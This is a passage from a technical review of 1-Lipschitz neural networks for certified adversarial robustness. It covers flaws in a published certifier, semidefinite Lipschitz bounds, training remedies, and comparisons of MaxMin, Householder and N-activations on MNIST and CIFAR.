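Dividing this matrix by 0.908 would leave a spectral norm of 1.10. Ten such layers could give a network a Lipschitz constant of 2.6 when its designer believes it is 1-Lipschitz. Gram iteration needs a matrix multiplication at every step, so it is slow to use during training but practical to run once at the end.

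### Flaws in a published certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the certification code that Leino and colleagues released for Lipschitz-based classifiers. They found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

The first is in the rescaling step of power iteration, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer has very small weights, this addition is larger than the length, and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

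Tobler and colleagues exploited this on an ordinary MNIST classifier with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The code then returned a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images.

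The second flaw is that the code certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. The third is that floating-point rounding reduced the Lipschitz constants of networks with extremely small weights to zero.

To rule out such errors, Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration, computes with exact fractions and keeps track of the error whenever it shortens a number. For each pair of classes, it multiplies the norm bounds of all layers but the last by the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. The certified radius is then

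min over i of (f_c − f_i) / (K‖w_c − w_i‖),

where c is the predicted class, f_i is the score of class i, w_i is its row of weights and K is the bound for the earlier layers. Singla and colleagues use the same formula with K = 1 so that the last layer need not be orthogonal. They keep each row at length one but let its direction change freely. If the rows are perpendicular, their distance is √2 and the formula reduces to the usual margin/√2.

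On networks trained for robustness in the normal way, the old code's results were nearly right. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, the new certifier certified 95.74% of test predictions at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old one. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, the new certifier certified 46.12%, 0.30 points less than the old one. The flaws therefore matter most when someone supplies a manipulated network or input, or when weights become unusually small.

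The new certifier took 17 minutes to compute the bounds for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. It covers only dense ReLU networks without biases. Its proof relies only on ReLU being 1-Lipschitz, and biases cancel when one compares two inputs, so extending it to dense MaxMin networks should be straightforward. The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but in practice networks round their results. Brau and colleagues point out that this gap grows when a network such as LipNeXt uses reduced precision to save time.

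### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

If every layer has a square or wide orthonormal Jacobian, so does the network, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly one. For other networks, the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it can be far too high. LipSDP computes a tighter bound with semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues.

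Pauli and colleagues replace LipSDP's condition on the slope of the activation with two other facts. Let a be the difference between two inputs to a GroupSort group and b the difference between the corresponding outputs. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so ‖b‖ ≤ ‖a‖, and it preserves the sum of the group, so a and b have the same sum. For every λ ≥ 0 and every number γ, positive or negative,

λ‖b‖² + γ(sum of b)² ≤ λ‖a‖² + γ(sum of a)².

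Each group has its own λ and γ. If we collect the terms of all groups in a symmetric matrix T, the inequality becomes bᵀTb ≤ aᵀTa. For a Householder activation, the squared length of the part perpendicular to v replaces the squared sum.

For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the program searches for the smallest ρ such that some T satisfies two conditions: neither T − W₂ᵀW₂ nor ρI − W₁ᵀTW₁ has a negative eigenvalue. If two inputs differ by d, then a = W₁d and

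‖W₂b‖² ≤ bᵀTb ≤ aᵀTa ≤ ρ‖d‖²,

so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ.

Suppose W₁ doubles the sum of a pair and halves its difference, while W₂ halves the sum and doubles the difference. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product of their norms is 4. With λ = 4 and γ = −15/8, the matrix T multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 1/4 and the direction (1, −1) by 4, and both conditions hold for ρ = 1. This is the correct answer because MaxMin keeps the sum of a pair and can only change the sign of its difference, so W₂ undoes the scaling by W₁.

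Pauli and colleagues computed bounds for MaxMin networks they had trained on MNIST without weight constraints. The table compares these bounds with a lower bound (the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs), the original LipSDP with MaxMin rewritten as ReLUs, and the product of norms.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | New bound | MaxMin as ReLUs | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
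| 2 layers, 32 units | 34.6 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| 5 layers, 64 units | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 layers, 64 units | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536 | 24,271 | – | 74,167 |

For the smallest network in the table, trying every permutation gave an upper bound of 37.8, so the new bound is at most slightly loose there. In the deeper networks, rewriting MaxMin as ReLUs gave worse bounds than multiplying the norms. For 18 layers, the new bound is a third of the product but still 45 times the sampled value. A certificate based on it would be very small, so a deep network still needs to be constrained during training, even with semidefinite bounds.

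The gains are larger in maximum-coordinate distance. For the network with five layers of 64 units, the new bound for one class score is 6,380, against 1.34 million for the product. The computations took one to 13 minutes on a laptop, but these networks are tiny for image classification.

Semidefinite bounds can also be unsound. The first version of LipSDP allowed a more general matrix T, but Pauli and colleagues note that the lemma behind it was wrong. T must be diagonal in the ReLU case. Solvers also return approximate solutions, so one should check the eigenvalue conditions separately before using √ρ in a certificate, and raise ρ slightly if they fail.

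## Training problems and their remedies

A gradient-preserving network keeps the gradient's norm constant from the last layer to the first, but the gradient's direction still depends on which values each layer swaps, so gradients from different inputs can cancel when training averages them over a batch. For example, the two-unit MaxMin network for |x| has slope 1 at x = 0.01 and −1 at x = −0.01. If an earlier layer computes x with an adjustable bias, and both inputs have the same gradient at the output, then their gradients with respect to the bias are equal and opposite, and averaging them leaves the bias unchanged.

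### Underfitting

An ordinary classifier can reduce its training loss by scaling up its scores, but the constraint on a 1-Lipschitz network prevents this. Prach and Lampert write that such networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. Hu and colleagues note that Lipschitz-based models often underfit even CIFAR-100.

The loss function is part of the problem. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, first converts scores into probabilities with softmax. Suppose the correct class scores 0.4 and nine other classes score 0. The certified radius is 0.283, twice 36/255, but softmax gives the correct class only 14% probability. The loss is 1.95, not far below the 2.30 of a uniform guess. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/4 before softmax raises the probability to 35%. Permitting a larger Lipschitz constant has the same effect, and Anil and colleagues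 tried constants of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for their MNIST classifiers. The certificate stays valid as long as the margin is divided by the permitted constant.

The table gives the rate at which each of four losses falls as the margin grows in a two-class problem.

| Loss | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.4 | Margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Cross-entropy with offset 0.4 and temperature 1/4 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
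| Hinge loss with threshold 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy minus half the certified radius | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

With plain cross-entropy, much of the gradient comes from inputs that already have large margins. Prach and Lampert subtract an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, which concentrates the gradient on inputs with small margins. The hinge loss becomes zero once the margin reaches 0.2, the margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255.

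Singla and colleagues describe the opposite problem: once cross-entropy is small, its gradient no longer enlarges the margin, even if the network could reach a larger one. They therefore subtract γ times the certified radius from the loss, as in the last row of the table. They apply this term only to correctly classified inputs, because including misclassified ones kept the other certificates small. On 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, γ = 0.5 raised the five-layer network's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 26.92% to 31.88% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.52 points. With γ = 1, certified accuracy reached 34.60%, but clean accuracy fell by 1.96 points.

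With many classes, an orthogonal last layer can also hinder training. Its rows must stay perpendicular, so turning one class's row forces others to turn. The alternative from Singla and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this by fixing only the length of each row. In a 15-layer MaxMin network on CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 42.92% to 47.72% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.81% to 33.52%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

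Large networks on small datasets can overfit instead. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute such losses to robust overfitting and add generated training images to counter it. Low certified accuracy on both training and test images indicates underfitting, while a large gap between the two indicates overfitting.

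Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, reduces overfitting less with MaxMin than with ReLU. When Anil and colleagues trained LeNet on 300 MNIST images without a Lipschitz constraint, dropout reduced the test error from 12.40% to 7.30% with ReLU, but only from 12.14% to 10.64% with MaxMin.

### FullSort trains worse than MaxMin

FullSort needed only three layers to solve the cone test, while MaxMin did not solve it even with seven. In classification, however, FullSort had the highest test error of the five activations that Anil and colleagues compared on MNIST, under all seven training schemes. Without constraints, its error was 3.53%, against 1.47% for MaxMin, a much wider gap than with the orthonormal weights described earlier.

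Test errors alone do not show whether FullSort overfits or is hard to optimise, but the dropout results suggest that it is hard to optimise. In the unconstrained network, dropout reduced the error for ReLU, MaxMin and GroupSort with groups of four, but slightly increased FullSort's error, to 3.62%.

A likely cause is that small changes reorder a large group much more often than a pair. Suppose a layer sorts 1,024 values that resemble independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Near the middle, neighbours in the sorted order are about 0.0024 apart, so raising one value by 0.01 moves it past about four others. All five values change position, so the next layer multiplies them by different weights. With MaxMin, the same change moves the value past its partner only about 0.4% of the time.

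For a classifier, the simplest remedy is to sort activations in pairs or groups of four. If a task needs FullSort, orthonormal weights are a sensible starting point, since they reduced FullSort's MNIST error more than spectral normalization did.

### Accuracy falls in deep networks

Singla and colleagues trained networks of 5 to 40 skew orthogonal convolutions on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent.

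| Layers | MaxMin, clean | MaxMin, certified | Householder, clean | Householder, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.78 | 59.18 | 76.30 | 60.12 |
| 10 | 76.45 | 60.86 | 76.86 | 61.52 |
| 15 | 76.68 | 61.36 | 77.41 | 61.92 |
| 20 | 76.90 | 61.87 | 76.99 | 61.76 |
| 25 | 75.24 | 60.17 | 76.37 | 61.50 |
| 30 | 74.51 | 59.06 | 75.25 | 59.90 |
| 35 | 73.73 | 58.50 | 75.44 | 61.05 |
| 40 | 71.63 | 54.39 | 73.24 | 58.12 |

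With MaxMin, clean accuracy falls by 5.27 points and certified accuracy by 7.48 points between 20 and 40 layers. At 40 layers, Householder's clean accuracy is 1.61 points higher than MaxMin's and its certified accuracy is 3.73 points higher, but both networks remain well below their 20-layer versions. On CIFAR-100, with the freer last layer, certified accuracy falls from 33.48% to 29.71% with MaxMin and from 34.22% to 32.79% with Householder. The tables give no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the decline beyond 20 layers is much larger and appears on both datasets.

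The decline with depth must come from optimisation or generalisation, because the deeper network can represent anything the shallower one can. A skew orthogonal layer with a zero kernel is the identity, and MaxMin leaves an already sorted pair unchanged, so the extra layers could pass their inputs through unchanged.

Layers that are only approximately orthogonal may contribute to training problems. Prach and Lampert report that the original skew orthogonal method used five terms of the exponential series during training and twelve afterwards. For a skew matrix of spectral norm 1.8, the error bound is about 0.16 per layer with five terms, but negligible with twelve. The network optimised in training can therefore differ from the one used at test time, and the difference can grow with depth. Computing the training loss once with five terms and once with twelve would reveal such a mismatch.

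Depth causes more trouble in some architectures than in others. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, which updates orthogonal matrices directly, on 400 ImageNet classes. At a fixed width of 2,048, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. With the parameter count fixed at one billion, 32 layers worked best, reaching 30.0%, compared with 28.9% for 128 narrower layers.

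For a network of skew orthogonal convolutions, it makes sense to try 10 to 20 layers before adding more. Householder activations are worth testing if the design needs more layers than that.

### Starting values

Training can stall if the starting weights shrink the signal. In *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) analysed almost-orthogonal layers with ReLU and independent random weights. They found that changing the variance of the starting weights has no effect, because each layer divides its weights by a quantity that grows in proportion to them. In square layers without biases, the variance of the signal at least halves with each layer, so at most 1/1024 of it remains after ten layers.

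MaxMin avoids the shrinking of the signal that ReLU causes, but the linear layer can still shrink it. Almost-orthogonal rescaling divides by a sum that includes the overlaps between columns, and random columns overlap slightly with all the others. With 1,024 units and normally distributed starting weights, these overlaps add up to reduce the squared length of the signal by a factor of about 26 per layer. Starting from an orthogonal matrix avoids this because its columns do not overlap.

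Activations with learnable parameters need good starting values too. The N-activation, the zigzag with two learnable thresholds, can start as anything from the identity to the absolute value. Prach and Lampert compared three starts on CIFAR-10, with these clean accuracies and certified accuracies at 36/255, in per cent:

| Start | Almost-orthogonal, clean | Almost-orthogonal, certified | Convex potential, clean | Convex potential, certified |
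|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating absolute value and identity | 72.9 | 60.7 | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| Identity | 65.3 | 51.2 | 75.4 | 63.0 |
| Random thresholds | 70.1 | 56.8 | 73.1 | 59.9 |

Initializing the activations as the identity makes a network of almost-orthogonal layers linear. Training must then separate the two thresholds of each unit before the network can become nonlinear, and a narrow gap between them affects only the few inputs that fall inside it. Identity initialization is harmless with convex potential layers because they contain a ReLU, which makes the network nonlinear from the first step.

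The random start draws the size of each threshold on a logarithmic scale between 0.00001 and 1. About 64% of units therefore have both thresholds within 0.1 of zero and begin close to the identity. This may explain why the random start ranks between the other two with almost-orthogonal layers, but not why it is the worst of the three with convex potential layers.

Initializing the units alternately as the absolute value and the identity matches MaxMin up to a rotation before and after the activation. The absolute-value units start with thresholds of −100 and 0. Inputs hardly ever fall below −100, so the lower threshold receives no gradient, and these units are unlikely to develop a second bend. The identity units can still develop two bends.

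An implementation that starts the activation as the identity must also break the tie between the thresholds. If the minimum and maximum functions split the gradient evenly when the thresholds are equal, both thresholds always move together and the unit stays linear. Prach and Lampert's network must have become nonlinear, since 65.3% is far above what a linear classifier reaches on CIFAR-10. Householder activations avoid the problem by starting at 90°, where they equal MaxMin.

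### Learning rates

Using the same learning rate for the thresholds and the weights lowered the accuracy of Prach and Lampert's networks. Moving a lower threshold by 0.01 shifts the output by 0.02 at every image position where the channel's input is below that threshold, so one small step can change much of a layer's output.

One remedy has been to rescale the threshold parameters by a factor of 1/10. How much this slows the threshold updates depends on the optimiser. If p is the stored parameter and p/10 is the threshold, gradient descent moves the threshold only a hundredth as much, because the factor divides both the gradient for p and the effect of each change in p by 10. With Adam, which largely cancels the scale of the gradient, the reduction is about tenfold. Setting a separate learning rate for the thresholds is a clearer way to slow their updates.

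Spline activations have more parameters and need more careful training. Prach and Lampert report that Ducotterd and colleagues used three learning rates and auxiliary loss functions to train theirs. The N-activation has only two parameters per unit, so it avoids much of this tuning.

The best learning rate also depends on the linear layer. After a random search on CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert chose 0.025 for almost-orthogonal layers, 0.1 for skew orthogonal layers and 0.4 for convex potential layers. If an experiment changes the linear layer along with the activation but keeps the old learning rate, the comparison may mostly reflect a poorly chosen rate.

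### Keeping weights orthogonal at a reasonable cost

Running only a few Björck steps until the end of training saves time. Anil and colleagues measured 0.059 seconds for three steps on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, less than a third of the time for ten.

Switching to more Björck steps can change the network. Three steps raise a singular value of 0.1 to only 0.33, while fifteen raise it to almost one, so a direction that the network learned to use at a third of full strength would become three times as strong. Anil and colleagues found that increasing the number of steps towards the end of training did not hurt classification. Using the full number for the last few epochs is safer than switching only after training. It is also safer to measure accuracy again on the final weights.

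Hu and colleagues avoid repeated orthonormalization by multiplying each orthogonal weight matrix by exp(Δ) at every update, where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix, so the product stays orthogonal. For the smallest updates, they replace the exponential with I + Δ + Δ²/2. This saves time but pushes singular values slightly above one. At the largest update for which they use this formula, the increase is at most 0.02% over 1,000 steps. A singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch resets all singular values to one. The same reset should follow the last update before certification.

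The pseudocode in their paper needs two corrections. It exponentiates the projected gradient itself, but should first multiply it by Xᵀ to make it skew-symmetric. It also divides by Adam's second moment instead of its square root. Brau and colleagues know of no method that updates convolution kernels directly in this way. LipNeXt avoids the problem by shifting channels instead of convolving them.

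### Low-precision training

Direct updates also make it easier to train with 16-bit numbers. LipNeXt trained stably on ImageNet in bfloat16, a format that keeps between two and three significant digits. LiResNet, an earlier network, estimates the norm of each block by power iteration and penalises the product of these norms. It occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, so Hu and colleagues trained it with 32-bit numbers. Networks that convolve through Fourier transforms gain little from low-precision hardware because they need complex numbers.

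Even when training is stable, rounding can make the certificate inexact. Rounding a large random orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 raises its largest singular value by about 0.2%. Over 32 such matrices, the bound on the Lipschitz constant grows by about 7%. Users can account for this by computing the bound from the rounded weights, or reduce the error by running the final network and its certification in higher precision.

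### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Check | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy on training and test images | Training margins against the target margin | Lower temperature, margin-based loss, wider network |
| Certified accuracy much lower on test images | The gap at each radius | More or generated training data |
| Poor results only with many classes | Whether the last layer is orthogonal | Unit-length rows with free directions |
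| Worse results with larger groups | The same network with MaxMin | Pairs or groups of four |
| Accuracy falls as layers are added | A shallower network; training loss with the full series | 10 to 20 layers, or Householder |
| Loss hardly moves at the start | Signal length after each layer | Orthogonal starting weights |
| Learnable activation does worse than MaxMin | Its starting shape and step size | Start as MaxMin, with a smaller learning rate |
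| Accuracy changes when training ends | Singular values before and after the switch | Full number of steps in the last epochs |

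## How much certified accuracy the activation adds

Papers usually introduce a new activation alongside other improvements, such as a new linear layer, a new loss or a larger network, so the headline figure measures their combined effect. To measure the activation's own contribution, an experiment has to change only the activation and keep the linear layers, loss, training data, network size and target radius the same.

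Each activation should also get the same tuning effort, which can lead to different settings. When Li and colleagues estimated Wasserstein distances, they tried four learning rates and found that 0.001 worked best with ReLU and 0.0001 with MaxMin, so a single rate would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Anil and colleagues compared the two activations in large residual networks on CIFAR-10, without a Lipschitz constraint, using optimiser settings that suited ReLU. Clean accuracy was 95.29% with ReLU and 94.57% with MaxMin, and part of that gap may come from the settings.

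### How large a difference has to be

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. If a network certifies 60% of them, the standard error due to the choice of test images is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) = 0.0049, or about half a percentage point.

When two networks are tested on the same images, the difference in their certified accuracy depends only on the images that exactly one of them certifies. If there are 1,000 such images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 points. Papers rarely report this count, so half a point is a reasonable rule of thumb.

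Training adds a second source of variation, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Li and colleagues trained each network five times. For their larger CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at 36/255 had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The experiments on Householder and N-activations described below give one figure per network and no repeats.

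### From ReLU to MaxMin on MNIST

In the clearest test of this change, from 2019, Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They bounded the infinity-norms of the weights so that the Lipschitz constant K was at most 1,000, and used a hinge loss that is zero once the margin reaches aK, where a was 0.1 or 0.3.

They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts an image to increase the loss while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The table gives error rates in per cent. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

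| a | Activation | Clean error | Error under attack at 0.1 | Error under attack at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ReLU | 6.2 | 89.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin | 1.9 | 44.4 | 99.8 |
| 0.3 | ReLU | 16.9 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| 0.3 | MaxMin | 5.3 | 24.4 | 77.7 |

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness cannot explain this gap. The MaxMin network with a = 0.3 has a lower clean error than the ReLU network with a = 0.1, and its error under attack at 0.1 is 65 points lower.

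The gap between MaxMin and ReLU appears to depend on the demand for large margins. In a separate comparison with infinity-norm constraints, Anil and colleagues looked only at clean error, which was 2.25% with ReLU and 2.28% with MaxMin. The two activations also differed little in clean error in LeNet networks with orthonormal weights. Across five training sets of 300 to 10,000 MNIST images, ReLU had the lower error three times and MaxMin twice.

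The result may not hold for Euclidean distance. Infinity-norm bounds are especially restrictive for ReLU networks, because extra depth does not help them represent functions such as |x|.

### What the attacks prove

Some images that withstand one attack may be vulnerable to a better one, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. With a = 0.1, certified accuracy at 0.1 is therefore at most 10.3% for ReLU and 55.6% for MaxMin, but its exact value cannot be determined from the attacks.

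The measured error also depends on the strength of the attack. Against the MaxMin network with a = 0.1, a simpler, single-step attack produced an error of 36.3% at 0.1, eight points less than PGD. PGD did not work well against the MaxMin network trained with a = 0.3, so Anil and colleagues had to change its loss, run it for 200 steps and start it closer to the original image. If an attack works less well on one network than on another, the comparison overstates the robustness of the network that is harder to attack.

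The training target also explains why attacks of size 0.1 succeeded on many images. In maximum-coordinate distance, a margin of aK certifies a radius of a/2. With a = 0.1, an image that just reaches the target is therefore certified only to a radius of 0.05, half the size of the smaller attack.

Anil and colleagues also plot a proven lower bound on accuracy. They describe comparing the margin with Kε, but a valid certificate needs a margin above 2Kε. If the plot follows that description, each bound holds only at half the stated radius. The mistake affects both activations equally, so it does not change their order. Anil and colleagues report larger margins with MaxMin, and at the same K a larger margin means a larger certified radius. The test therefore also supports MaxMin on proven robustness, but the paper has no table of certified accuracy to show the size of the gain.

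Attacks and certificates can even rank two networks in opposite orders. Li and colleagues compared their larger CIFAR-10 network with an earlier one by Qian and Wegman at radius 36/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Wegman | 79.15 | 72.07 | 44.46 |
| Li and colleagues | 72.16 | 64.12 | 58.26 |

Qian and Wegman designed their network to withstand attacks rather than to produce certificates. Its accuracy under attack is eight points higher, but its certified accuracy is almost 14 points lower.

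### ReLU and MaxMin on colour images

Li and colleagues used MaxMin in all their own CIFAR-10 classifiers, so their accuracy tables compare linear layers, not activations. The tables also list two ReLU networks by Wong and colleagues, the better of which had a certified accuracy of 51.96% at radius 36/255, 6.3 points below the best network by Li and colleagues. Wong and colleagues also used a different training method and a different kind of certificate, so this gap does not measure the effect of MaxMin.

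Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the activation in a Wasserstein distance test. They trained a generator on STL-10, a set of colour photographs, and estimated the distance between its images and real ones. A higher estimate is closer to the true distance. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Linear layers | ReLU | MaxMin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 7.06 ± 0.72 | 7.39 ± 0.31 | 5% |
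| Orthonormal reshaped kernels | 7.82 ± 0.21 | 8.95 ± 0.12 | 14% |
| Block convolution | 8.28 ± 0.19 | 9.91 ± 0.11 | 20% |

The reshaped-kernel method makes the flattened kernel orthonormal and then scales it down to keep the convolution 1-Lipschitz, which can leave many of the convolution's singular values below one. Only the block convolution preserves the gradient norm.

MaxMin helped most where the linear layers also preserved the gradient. With spectral normalization, its advantage was smaller than the spread between runs. Testing MaxMin with linear layers that preserve the gradient poorly could therefore hide most of its benefit. The percentages do not translate into certified accuracy, because the best function for this task has slope one almost everywhere, which a classifier does not need.

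Later work mostly assumes that MaxMin outperforms ReLU. Both Singla and colleagues and Prach and Lampert use MaxMin as their baseline without testing ReLU. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states in its background section that MaxMin performs better than ReLU because it preserves the gradient norm, and cites the 2016 and 2019 papers. The theory and the MNIST test make a gain on CIFAR-10 likely, but these comparisons do not show how large it would be.

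### From MaxMin to Householder

Singla and colleagues introduced the Householder activation together with two changes described earlier. They let the rows of the last layer point in any direction, as long as each row has length one, and they added certificate regularisation, which subtracts γ times the certified radius from the loss of each correctly classified image.

With the freer last layer, the certificate divides the difference between two scores by the distance between the two classes' rows. Perpendicular rows are √2 apart, while rows at an angle of 60° are 1 apart. A score difference of 0.2 therefore certifies a radius of 0.14 when the rows are perpendicular and 0.2 when they are at 60°.

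Singla and colleagues first let the row lengths vary as well, but the rows often grew long and the certificates were small. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten also multiplies the score differences and the distances between rows by ten, so the certified radii don't change. Unless the row lengths are fixed, training can use this scaling to lower the cross-entropy loss without making the network more robust.

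The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for networks with 15 skew orthogonal layers. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 61.36 | 29.66 | 28.81 | 10.73 |
| Freer last layer | – | – | 33.52 | 13.76 |
| Householder instead of MaxMin | 61.92 | 31.10 | 33.97 | 13.81 |
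| Certificate regularisation | 62.96 | 35.47 | 34.54 | 15.09 |

On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, the total gain is 5.81 points, of which Householder contributes 1.44 and the regulariser 4.37. On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, the total gain is 5.73 points, of which the last layer contributes 4.71 and Householder 0.45.

Singla and colleagues trained networks of eight depths, from 5 to 40 layers. The average gains over all eight, in points, are:

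| Change | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer last layer, with MaxMin | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| MaxMin to Householder | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Certificate regularisation, with Householder | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

At a radius of 36/255, Householder did better than MaxMin in 15 of the 16 comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, Householder would do at least this well about once in 3,900 experiments. Random variation between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, even without repeated runs. Numerical error in the layers does not explain it either, because no accuracy changed by more than 0.01 points when Singla and colleagues recomputed the certificates with measured Lipschitz constants.

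The averages still overstate what Householder adds to a network of well-chosen depth. On CIFAR-10, about 60% of its total gain comes from the networks with 35 and 40 layers, where MaxMin trains poorly. A designer would normally choose the depth separately for each activation, so the next table compares the best certified accuracy at any depth, with the number of layers in brackets. The CIFAR-100 networks all have the freer last layer.

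| Test set and radius | Best with MaxMin | Best with Householder |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 61.87 (20) | 61.92 (15) |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 31.08 (20) | 31.10 (15) |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 33.52 (15) | 34.30 (10) |
| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | 14.10 (20) | 14.57 (20 and 25) |

On CIFAR-10 the difference disappears, and on CIFAR-100 it is 0.5 to 0.8 points. Using the test images to select the best depth inflates both columns a little. Householder's main benefit in these experiments is that accuracy depends less on choosing the right depth.

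Even in the deepest networks, other changes can improve certified accuracy about as much as replacing MaxMin with Householder. On CIFAR-10, a 40-layer MaxMin network with the freer last layer had a certified accuracy of 58.27% at radius 36/255, compared with 58.12% for the Householder network without that layer.

Singla and colleagues report results for certificate regularisation only with Householder activations. Their tables therefore do not show whether Householder still improves certified accuracy when the loss rewards large margins, or whether MaxMin would gain as much from the same loss.

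The paper also gives the regulariser's weight γ as 0.5 in the description of the experiments and as 0.1 in the explanations of the tables. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, γ = 0.1 raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 1.1 points and γ = 0.5 by 5.0 points. The gains on the CIFAR-10 test set are between 4.3 and 5.1 points at every depth, so those networks were almost certainly trained with γ = 0.5.

### From MaxMin to the N-activation

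Prach and Lampert compared MaxMin with their N-activation, a zigzag with two learnable thresholds, on three datasets and with three kinds of linear layer. On each dataset, they used the same architecture, loss and training length for both activations. Each cell gives the change in certified accuracy, in percentage points, at 36/255 and then at 108/255.

| Linear layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
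|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal | +0.1, +0.6 | +0.2, +0.1 | +0.1, +0.1 |
| Convex potential | +0.8, +0.4 | +0.1, +0.5 | +0.3, 0.0 |
| Skew orthogonal | −0.1, +0.7 | −0.6, +0.1 | +0.9, +0.2 |

At 36/255, the radius for which Prach and Lampert tuned their networks, the N-activation did better in seven of nine comparisons. Its advantage averaged 0.2 points across the nine, with a standard error of 0.15. If the two activations were equally good, a result at least this favourable to N would occur about 9% of the time, so the test does not establish an improvement at this radius.

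The evidence is slightly stronger at 108/255, with eight gains and one tie. But the average gain is only 0.3 points, and 108/255 is one of four radii in the table, so some caution is warranted.

The tuning was not quite equal either, because Prach and Lampert adjusted the N-activation's starting values and step size, while MaxMin has no parameters to adjust. Their comparison of starting values showed that a poor choice can lower certified accuracy by far more than the N-activation gains over MaxMin.

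Both losses at 36/255 occurred with skew orthogonal layers, and Prach and Lampert suggest that the best activation may depend on the linear layer. The same layers produced the largest gain, 0.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Each result comes from a single run, so the pattern could easily be chance.

Prach and Lampert expected that a more expressive activation would fit the training data better and therefore raise certified accuracy. They concluded that expressiveness is not that important in practice, at least in their setup, and that 1-Lipschitz networks may have other fundamental limits. Their result is consistent with the earlier folding argument that deep enough MaxMin networks can approximate the same functions on bounded inputs.

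### The block reflector network

The 2025 network of Lai and colleagues, BRONet, takes its name from a linear layer that applies a reflection to several directions at once. For a matrix V with m rows and n linearly independent columns, the layer multiplies its input by

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves everything perpendicular to that space unchanged. It is therefore orthogonal for any such V, and training can adjust V freely.

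If V is a single column v of length one, W is the Householder matrix I − 2vvᵀ. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the linear layer always swaps its two input values, whereas MaxMin swaps them only when they are in the wrong order.

V needs fewer columns than rows. If it is square, its columns span the whole space and W is −I whatever the values in V, so training cannot change W. A narrow V also saves time and memory.

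A single layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric. A 90° rotation, for example, is orthogonal but not symmetric, though two reflections in sequence can produce it. Lai and colleagues still found that deep networks of these layers were competitive with networks built from other orthogonal convolutions.

For convolutions, the method applies the formula separately at each frequency of the Fourier transform. It needs no truncated series or repeated approximation, so it avoids one source of error in the certificate. The method first pads the image with zeros to limit wrap-around effects at the edges, and removing the padding afterwards causes a small loss of norm.

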